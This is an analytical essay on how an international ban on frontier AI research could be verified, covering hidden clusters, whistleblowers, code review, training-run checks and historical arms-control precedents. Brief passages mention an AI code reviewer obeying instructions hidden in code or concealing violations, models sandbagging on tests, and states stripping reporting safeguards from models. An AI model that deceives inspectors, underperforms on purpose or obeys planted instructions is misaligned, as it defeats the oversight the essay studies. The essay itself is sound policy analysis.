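All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research restrictions. A hidden cluster can run both banned experiments and AI systems that generate ideas and write the code, with nobody screening what those systems do.

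As long as people do most of the research, a secret project needs scarce experts as well as chips. Scher puts the number of people who can advance the frontier in the tens of thousands at most. A government could watch many of them, and any of them might reveal the project. Once AI systems can do the work, the project can run more copies of them instead of recruiting people. It then needs only chips and the weights of a capable model, which a state could probably steal if they weren't published.

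Some people would remain involved. Baker and colleagues mention leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But an electrician in a secret data centre may know only that it contains computers, which is weaker evidence than a researcher could give. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of scientists. However, inspectors could monitor only the AI systems running on chips they have found.

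A project with 100 hidden chips, however, would have to divide them between running its AI researchers and testing their ideas. To match the pace of a leading laboratory, it would probably need a cluster large enough to risk detection. Inspectors who could find every cluster above 1,000 chips would therefore slow covert research considerably, even if they never found a smaller one. They still could not rule out that a project with only eight chips would make a lucky discovery.

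### Whether results must eventually be scaled up

A hidden discovery matters much less if its owners can't use it. Researchers need more chips to test which ideas hold up at scale, and still more to train a powerful model. An agreement would place nearly all the largest clusters under monitoring. Scher expects covert teams to want those clusters for their final training runs, where inspectors could check for unfamiliar methods. On this view, a ban on research could succeed even if no one detected the small experiments.

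The protection this gives a halt depends on how much compute the final run takes. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would have to run for more than three years. A discovery that cut the compute needed a hundredfold would shorten the run to 12 days. So the discoveries that inspectors most need to catch also require the least scaling up. Some discoveries, such as a better way of using inference to improve an existing model's performance, might need no large training run.

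A state could also spread a large run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and assume that this costs 30% more than using a single site. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, below the level at which satellite detection has proved reliable.

Finally, a government could keep its discovery secret for years, then leave the agreement and use its declared data centres openly. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. On-site inspectors would notice almost immediately, but other governments would have less than two weeks to stop it.

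## People, records and finished models as evidence of banned research

Power meters and satellites can't identify most banned experiments, so inspectors would have to rely largely on evidence from researchers, their files and the models they produce. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) gives the fullest list of ways to use this evidence. It covers only how one government could check that another was enforcing a ban, and leaves open which research an agreement should ban.

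Scher describes 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring known organisations and five for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three would stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Five of the 28 don't verify anything by themselves, but Scher includes them because they would make cheating less likely. For example, national leaders could declare that taking part in a covert AI project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

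Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, and describes the paper as "early work". Other fields already use many of these methods, but nobody has tried using any of them to verify a ban on AI research. In a talk a year earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of such a ban one of the weak points of the plan and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

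### Three kinds of violator

The mechanisms are meant for three different kinds of opponent. The hardest to catch is a state running a secret project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centre. Inspectors may not know the project exists. Established AI companies are easier to monitor because everyone knows where they are and they generally obey the law, but they are the best at AI research. The third kind is an academic or other researcher with few resources, who may continue the research out of conviction. Scher expects such people to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

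Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. The figure is speculative and depends on credible enforcement. If it is roughly right, the threat of punishment could contribute more to a halt than inspections. If algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain each year at full effort, a hundredfold safety margin would last 4.2 years. With a tenth of the effort, it would last 42 years, assuming progress slows in proportion to effort. But much of the remaining effort might be in a secret state project, whose staff would have their government's protection.

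### How many people inspectors would have to watch

In the notes to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups that inspectors might need to watch.

| Group | Rough number of people |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
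| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The 5,000 figure comes from counting the 2,708 contributors named in publications about six companies' models, then allowing for companies that don't publish such lists. The smallest figure is based partly on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

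Intelligence agencies could plausibly track a few thousand people. That might be enough to notice a government assembling a team to rival a leading company, but it would help much less in finding a single new idea. The Muon optimiser came out of a public contest, and the next useful method could come from someone the agencies aren't tracking. Watching all 70,000 conference attendees would cover more of the likely inventors, but it would mean monitoring tens of thousands of people who would never break the rules.

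### Whistleblowers

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. Scher and Thiergart think a whistleblower programme could be running in under a year, since it needs no new technology. But a government with something to hide may be monitoring its researchers' phones, computers and movements, making it harder for them to report.

To get around this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each country regularly send all its relevant AI staff to a building that foreign inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so no one could tell from the visits who had talked. Employees could read there what their employer had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. They could describe a violation in general terms but not hand over code or models. Inspectors would then look for independent evidence before accusing anyone.

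This should work well for a declared company whose staff know that its reports are false. A secret project would not send its people. Inspectors could ask why a well-known researcher never came, but they wouldn't know to ask about an unknown one.

Under the draft agreement, governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. Scher also favours strong incentives, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. That formula would be hard to use in a treaty, because if the violator is a government, there may be no fine to share. The other parties would then need a reward fund. Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see such payments as bribing people to betray their country.

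*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on who comes forward. It covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons. At least 57% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Financial rewards seem to have motivated only about a quarter, but just four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

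These findings suggest a ban would get more reports if researchers believed in it. A scientist who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has a strong reason to report a secret project, while one who thinks the ban is foolish may need a large reward. However, Beri and Baker chose their cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers, almost three-quarters of them in the United States. The sample contains nobody who kept quiet or whose government silenced them before the story got out, so it can't show how often people report what they know.

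Reports may also come late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, often to someone inside the organisation. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. Eight H100s could provide enough compute in that time for about 750 projects the size of the median innovation in Barnett's catalogue, on the draft agreement's assumptions about chip speed.

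### How detection depends on the size of a project

A simple calculation shows why the number of participants matters so much. If each of N people has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table assumes that p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. For comparison, the last column uses the highest of three estimates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016).

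| People who know | Chance of a report in one year, p = 1% | Chance over five years, p = 1% | Chance in one year, p = 0.0245% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 12% |

If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, a team the size of GPT-4's, whose paper names 287 contributors, would have a 94% chance of exposure within a year. A team of five would probably stay hidden for over a decade.

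Grimes wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret, and estimated the chance that each person involved would expose the secret in a given year. The estimates come from three real scandals, including the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, and range from 0.0004% to 0.0245%. They are deliberately low because Grimes counted everyone who might have known, which for the surveillance programme meant all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. If only 300 had known, the estimate for that programme would rise a hundredfold, to about 0.04%. That is still far below 1%, even though Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes the estimates higher. A good reporting channel, with asylum and rewards, might raise the figure considerably, but nobody knows by how much.

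The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to report. In a real project, the same security service vets everyone, and colleagues may share beliefs or fears, so a large project may be less likely to be exposed than the formula implies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government has chosen and watched its staff so well that nobody will ever talk, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposing a 500-person project within a year falls from 99% to 50%. For a team of five, the chance hardly changes.

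A government can also limit what each person knows. An engineer who believes a project is lawful has nothing to report, so N should include only people who know enough to recognise a violation.

### When AI systems replace the people

Automation would remove much of this evidence. If five people and a large number of AI agents can do the work of 500 researchers, the yearly chance of a report in the example drops from 99% to 5%.

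Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to report violations and refuse to take part in them. A violator would then need someone to remove that training or build a system without it, and that person could become a whistleblower. This might work for models that stay on a company's own servers. A state that had obtained a capable model's weights could assign a few trusted engineers to remove the safeguard, so the measure would add only a handful of potential informants. An AI system on an isolated network also could not contact inspectors.

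Scher's non-proliferation measures are meant to prevent this situation. One idea is to limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. That could restrict future models, but not the capable coding models people already have. Keeping weights secret would help if companies could protect them, though Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state.

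### Intelligence, interviews and searches

Intelligence agencies are the main alternative when nobody inside a project talks, because they don't need the other side's cooperation. They can investigate a known target by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and looking for payments for chips or new staff. To find an unknown project, they could start with the people able to run one. The draft agreement would let inspectors monitor the employment of researchers who had worked on restricted topics. If several experts in training large models left their jobs with no visible new employer, agencies could look for links between them.

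Small projects give intelligence agencies little to find. Scher and colleagues expect a determined agency to notice a large effort, but concede that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that smaller hidden data centres employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Agencies may also refuse to reveal how they know something, leaving other countries to decide whether to trust an accusation they can't check.

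Inspectors could separately interview researchers who had worked on frontier AI, ask each about the same agreed subjects, and look for conflicts with other answers or with employment and spending records. Even people who intend to lie may contradict one another. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The draft agreement would allow an official from the researcher's home government to sit in, but a researcher is unlikely to expose a state project in front of that official. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose would probably produce better evidence.

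Scher also lists polygraphs, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 10 of them violators, and the test flagged 80% of the violators and 5% of the innocent. It would flag 8 violators and about 500 innocent people. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

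If a tip or an interview points to a particular place, inspectors can search it. Researchers need to record their ideas and results, so a search may turn up notes, code or experiment logs. Scher suggests that an international judge approved by the host country issue the warrants. The draft agreement instead requires its Executive Council to reach consensus, so the United States and China could each block a search of their own sites.

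The host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Until then, inspectors could watch it and check departing vehicles. This should stop anyone from removing a large cluster, but it wouldn't stop someone inside from erasing the files.

### Checks inside known organisations

Inspectors could learn much more at a company that had agreed to monitoring. Auditors would work there permanently, with access to staff, meetings and daily records. They could notice what an occasional visitor would miss, such as a team whose official project seemed too small for its budget. But a company may run thousands of experiments a day, far more than a few auditors could examine.

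Scher therefore ranks automated code review highest for known organisations. An AI system would check the company's code, experiment logs and research documents against the rules. If it found a new training algorithm, for example, it would report this to inspectors without showing them the code. People would examine only the suspicious cases, which would protect trade secrets and save time.

The main weakness is that the system might not read everything. An engineer could write the important part on a private laptop, or divide it among harmless-looking programs. An AI reviewer might also make mistakes, follow instructions hidden in the code or, if it were misaligned, help conceal a violation. Inspectors could compare the reviewed code with what ran on the company's chips, but that requires checking the chips, which is still an unsolved problem.

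Advance registration would make researchers describe a project before starting it. Inspectors, or an automated system, would approve it, ask for changes or forbid it. Scher sees this mainly as a way to prevent accidents. It would also make it harder for a company that had never registered an experiment to claim it had misunderstood the rules. But registration relies on researchers describing their projects honestly.

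A company could make its records checkable later by entering a cryptographic fingerprint of its code in a shared ledger every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the code, but no longer matches if anyone alters it. Years later, inspectors could confirm that they were reading the original files, though not that the company had fingerprinted all of its code.

A simpler measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could choose signatories who were loyal or didn't know about the research. At a company that mostly wants to obey the law, it would at least force managers to ask whether any restricted research was taking place.

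### Looking for new methods in monitored training

If a covert team needs a monitored cluster for its final training run, inspectors get a second chance to catch research they missed.

Inspectors would begin with a record of the training methods known when the agreement took effect. Before a monitored run, the developer would submit all the code for it, and an automated reviewer would compare that code with the record. Inspectors would stop any run that used an unfamiliar method relevant to frontier AI and ask where the method came from. They could then look for the experiments that must have preceded it. They would also have to make sure that the chips ran only the submitted code.

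This is one of the most promising ideas in the catalogue because it doesn't require inspectors to find the original research. Checking whether a method is new is also easier than predicting how much it will improve a model. Scher would apply the check either to all training on monitored clusters or only to runs above a certain size. Covering all training would make it harder to perfect a new method in small steps.

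However, a project that trains only on hidden chips avoids the review. A developer might also disguise a new method as a combination of old ones. Some honest engineers will rediscover a banned idea, so a new method is evidence of research but not proof of a covert project.

A code review would miss improvements in the training data, so Scher proposes checking the data too, perhaps against limits on how much of it AI systems may generate or which subjects it may cover. Inspectors would first need proof that the developer had trained on the data it showed them, and methods for providing that proof aren't ready.

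### Models that are better than their compute explains

Finished models can also give away hidden research. If compute and methods are both frozen, new models shouldn't get much better. Inspectors could test a model, estimate how much compute known methods would need to reach the same score, and compare that with the amount the developer declared:

X = C_expected / C_declared

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 10^23 FLOP, but the model performs like those trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The ratio of apparent to declared compute, X, is then 6. The developer may have used a secret method or understated its compute, and either would justify an investigation.

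But a high X can have innocent explanations, since honest developers' models differ widely in efficiency. If the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles is symmetrical, about one honest model in ten would have an X above 6. If efficiency tripled each year, a company could therefore accumulate more than a year and a half of secret progress before its models looked unusual. A developer could also raise a model's score without any new algorithm by choosing data well, training on a stronger model's answers, or training on the test questions.

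A low score doesn't prove that a developer has avoided banned research. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a developer could train one to score badly. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, so this method is of little use against a secret project until someone releases the model or uses it openly. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

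### Which mechanisms suit which violators

No single mechanism works well against all three kinds of violator. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each mechanism would work, since there are no trials to draw on.

| Mechanism | Secret state project | Known company | Lone or academic researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Good if many people know, poor if few do | Good | Poor, since there may be no colleagues to report the work |
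| Intelligence gathering | Probably the best option, but weak against small teams | Good | Poor, unless the researcher publishes or buys many chips |
| Interviews | Limited by loyalty and fear | Good | Useful only for people inspectors already know about |
| Resident auditors | None | Good | Little, except at a monitored university |
| Automated code review | None | Good for the code it sees | Little outside monitored organisations |
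| Advance registration | None | Prevents accidents | Prevents accidents by people who want to comply |
| Review of monitored training | Good if the project needs declared chips | Good | Good if the method needs a large cluster |
| Tests for unexplained ability | Little while the model is secret | A reason to investigate | Little unless the researcher releases a model |

The strongest checks apply mainly to known companies, which are also the potential violators most likely to obey. A company that moved its work to a secret site would escape most of these checks, but it would have to hide the move from auditors and its own staff.

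Lone researchers would be almost impossible to monitor, but a law could still deter many of them and deprive them of funding, publication and collaborators. The hardest case is a small state project with loyal staff, which uses AI systems for most of its research and never needs a declared cluster. Only an intelligence agency or one of the project's few insiders would be likely to expose it.

### Privacy, false accusations and political misuse

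Whistleblower channels intrude on few people because they rely on volunteers. Software that records everything a researcher does at work is far more invasive, and Scher's suggestion of secure workplaces without personal devices goes further. Such measures might be reasonable for a few thousand people at frontier companies, many of whom already accept strict security. They would be much harder to justify for every academic in a neighbouring field, especially since academics could easily evade them by working at home.

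Monitoring also creates opportunities for theft. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would supply the resident auditors, so a European or Indian company could reasonably fear that its secrets would reach its largest competitors. Automated review that reports only possible violations would reduce this risk, if the company and the inspectors both trusted the software.

Rewards and grudges can produce false reports. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a grudge, although most of those also had moral reasons, and their reports were important enough to become well known. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Some awards were for earlier tips, so the figures don't give a success rate, but they show how many reports an office might have to sort through. Paying only for reports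 that inspectors can confirm would discourage people from making them up, but it would also discourage some honest people who had seen only part of a project.

A mistake about a country could be much more dangerous than a mistake about a company. The draft agreement would permit cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort when there was "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence. An accused country would normally have five days to explain itself. A single informant or a surprising test score should not be enough to justify force, but a country that had planted false evidence, or wanted an excuse to attack, might claim that it was.

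Letting a government's research agency read researchers' messages and search their homes also increases the danger that the government will use the agency against its critics. International approval of warrants and narrow limits on what inspectors may ask would help prevent foreign overreach, but they would do little to restrain a government that already controls its courts and police and whose own officials do the monitoring.

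## Historical record: how earlier restrictions on research were checked

Governments and scientists have restricted research in other fields many times since 1939. Scher and colleagues link the articles of their draft to existing agreements of this kind. The table compares nine restrictions by what they covered, what trace a violation would leave, how compliance was checked, and what happened.

| Restriction | Trace of a violation | Method of checking | Outcome |
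|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear secrets, since 1946 | Publications | Clearances, review before publication | Slowed the spread of weapon designs |
| Diversion of nuclear material, since 1970 | Missing material, large plants | Inspection of declared material | Missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991 |
| Nuclear tests in air, sea and space, 1963 | Fallout, flashes, sound waves | Each country's own sensors | The three original parties stopped these tests |
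| Underground nuclear tests, 1974 and 1996 | Seismic waves | Seismic networks | Large tests became hard to hide; tiny ones remain in dispute |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little at laboratory scale | No inspections | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Stockpiles, factories | Declarations and inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but some cheated |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Publications | Opinion of other scientists | No known violation |
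| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Grant applications and reports | Review by the funding agency | Paused some projects, with disputes over scope |
| US controls on cryptography, 1970s–2000 | Publications, exported products | Export licences, secrecy orders | Failed to contain the knowledge |

### Secrecy in atomic physics and cryptography

Physicists restricted nuclear research before any government did. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin showed that neutrons split uranium atoms, Leo Szilard of Columbia University asked other physicists to stop publishing on fission because he feared Germany would build a bomb. This first attempt failed, largely because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. But from June 1940, a committee of American scientists reviewed fission papers before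 publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers.

One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A similar silence about AI would reveal little today, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

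Congress turned secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft restricted technical information and left basic science unrestricted, but legislators found the two hard to separate, and the final Act restricted nearly all information about atomic energy. Its central category, Restricted Data, has explicitly included weapon design since 1954. Such data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

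The US Atomic Energy Act forbids people to pass nuclear secrets to anyone without clearance, but it doesn't forbid discovering them. Officials therefore mainly have to watch what people publish or share, which is much easier than detecting research. A similar rule for AI would slow the spread of new methods, but it wouldn't stop a covert project from using its own discoveries.

The government has seldom needed a court to enforce the rule. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies to end private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four complied. The commission already knew which companies were doing this research because it had given them permits.

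The exception came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance. The government found out because an academic who had seen a draft sent it to the Department of Energy. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical passages. The judge doubted that the passages amounted to a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. The government dropped the case after others published essentially the same information.

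A stolen design is not enough to build a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies stole designs from the wartime bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as did all nine countries that now have nuclear weapons. Using a stolen AI method also requires hardware, but the chips needed for a small experiment are easy to buy.

Cryptography had no such bottleneck. By 1973 mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the invention secret for over twenty years, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same idea in 1976. In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices, but withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

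The United States required export licences for strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

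The export rules also set a threshold, under which companies could readily get permission to export many products with keys of up to 40 bits, which intelligence agencies could break. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using ordinary workstations and a few larger computers. The limit had stayed the same while 40-bit keys became easier to break, and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in a similar way. By then companies needed strong encryption to do business online and were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption by keeping it out of many exported products for years, but they never stopped people from learning how it worked.

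AI research resembles cryptography in that thousands of people understand it, new methods spread as text or code, and companies stand to make a great deal of money from them. The main difference is that encryption runs on any computer, while training the most capable AI models still takes a large cluster.

### Inspecting material in Iraq

The international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons control material, which avoids the need to police ideas. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the model for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives inspections the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that countries don't divert nuclear material to explosives. IAEA inspectors count uranium and plutonium and don't examine physicists' calculations.

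Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They saw little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the secret effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers between 1981 and 1991, and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion.

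Iraq began its work on calutrons with unclassified data from the United States, which had used the machines in the 1940s and then abandoned them. Foreign experts and intelligence agencies overlooked the method because they thought it unpromising. They hadn't allowed for modern electronics, which made the machines much more reliable. Any laboratory could buy most of the equipment, and Iraq ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that wouldn't raise suspicion, then finished them at home. A verification regime that monitored only the most promising new AI methods could similarly overlook an old one.

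The production plant at Tarmiya was large, with a main building designed to draw power from 132 one-megawatt transformers. During the Gulf War, American planners thought the site might be a centrifuge or missile factory. When inspectors arrived in May 1991, they noticed that the power supply didn't fit Iraq's claim that the plant made transformers. An electrical engineer who fled the country during their visit told Western officials about the calutrons. In late June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp, chased a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving by the back, and photographed the equipment on board. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

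Inspectors took longer to find the weapon design work. An Iraqi declaration from earlier that year had omitted both the enrichment plants and the sites for developing the bomb, according to a UN report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In September, intelligence led inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad where officials had carelessly left documents. One progress report described theoretical calculations for an implosion bomb and early work on firing it. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get the papers back.

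Iraq's nuclear programme escaped routine inspection for years, even though it had 27,000 staff and a plant at Tarmiya built to use over 100 megawatts. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection of undeclared sites, but it never had, and no treaty member had asked it to. Inspectors gained access only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A hidden cluster of 100 H100 GPUs would draw about a thousandth as much power as the main building at Tarmiya, and the records of its experiments would fit on a memory stick.

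In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test dust and soil for nuclear material. Countries that join must also declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. This requirement is probably the closest precedent for an international register of AI research. However, a government can omit a secret project from its declaration, and AI experiments leave no particles for inspectors to find.

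### Test bans and seismic monitoring

Weapon designers use nuclear tests to find out whether an idea works. A test ban restricts only that stage of research, which is the stage that leaves a trace.

In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban on nuclear tests needed no inspectors, because other countries would record any explosion. President Eisenhower replied that those countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions. Verification remained the main obstacle through eight years of talks, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, with on-site inspections when nobody could tell whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb.

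The agreement among the experts did not last long. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, new American data showed that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. American scientists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal a hundredfold or more. With this technique, called decoupling, a test equal to 5,000 tons of TNT might look like one of about 50 tons.

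Negotiators then argued over how many inspections to allow. The United States lowered its demand from about 20 a year to seven, while the Soviet Union offered at most three and later withdrew the offer. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed within ten days to ban all others. Both sides could already detect tests in the air, in space and under water with their own equipment, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

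The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, because an outsider couldn't easily tell the two apart. This made the rule broader but much easier to check, and the same would be true of a ban on all new AI training.

Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France and China continued. The treaty still allowed underground tests if no radioactive debris crossed a border. American officials believed the Soviet Union had committed "technical violations", but the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that the two superpowers avoided criticizing each other publicly. The superpowers could comply because they could still test underground. Those tests became routine,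 and weapons research continued.

The United States responded to the detection problem with a research programme, Project Vela. Seismologists learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves, which travel through the Earth. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger waves along the surface. Depth also helps to identify earthquakes, because many start far deeper than anyone can drill.

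These advances made a limit on underground tests practical. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set the limit at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate delayed approval amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes. The arguments arose partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the dispute, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

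The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It still isn't in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but its monitoring network is already operating. In 2006 more than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. According to Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, the network has never missed a confirmed test. This record doesn't show that the network detects every test, because an undetected test would probably never be confirmed.

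Very small nuclear tests are still hard to detect. Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* discusses an unconfirmed allegation that China has tested weapons in secret. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test of the kind China is accused of conducting, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). American scientists have known about decoupling for more than 65 years.

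Seismologists had a major advantage over anyone trying to detect AI research because every underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so better instruments and analysis could reveal smaller tests. Better instruments might also find smaller AI clusters, but not reveal which methods researchers were testing on them.

Detection didn't always prevent testing. The nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium from late 1958, but the Soviet Union ended it in August 1961 with almost no warning and carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, which other countries could detect but not stop. Some bombs also don't need to be tested. The United States had never tested the uranium design it used on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six nuclear weapons without a full test. A test ban mainly holds back more advanced designs, much as a limit on large training runs would hold back only the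 AI systems that need them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no inspectorate. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but it does not list research among the banned activities. Vaccine developers study and grow the same germs as weapon makers, so the difference between them is often purpose and quantity. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

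After signing the convention, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, which also made real vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering.

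The programme left one conspicuous trace in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders had no access to the site and could not settle what had happened for 13 years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, an American-led team that had been allowed to visit the city showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

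Defectors exposed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, escaped to Britain in 1989 and described work that Western intelligence agencies had greatly underestimated. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of this account. American and British officials had begun visiting Biopreparat sites in 1991, but the Russian military never opened its own biological laboratories to them.

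These dates allow a rough estimate of how often insiders talk. If the programme had an average staff of 30,000 during the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one major defection in 450,000 person-years. That is a rate of about 0.0002% per person per year, half the lowest of Grimes's estimates for other conspiracies. If only one employee in a hundred knew enough to expose the programme, the rate among those who did was about 0.02%, close to Grimes's highest estimate. The Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave or to contact foreigners, so insiders elsewhere might talk more often. Still, the case shows that a large secret does not always come out soon.

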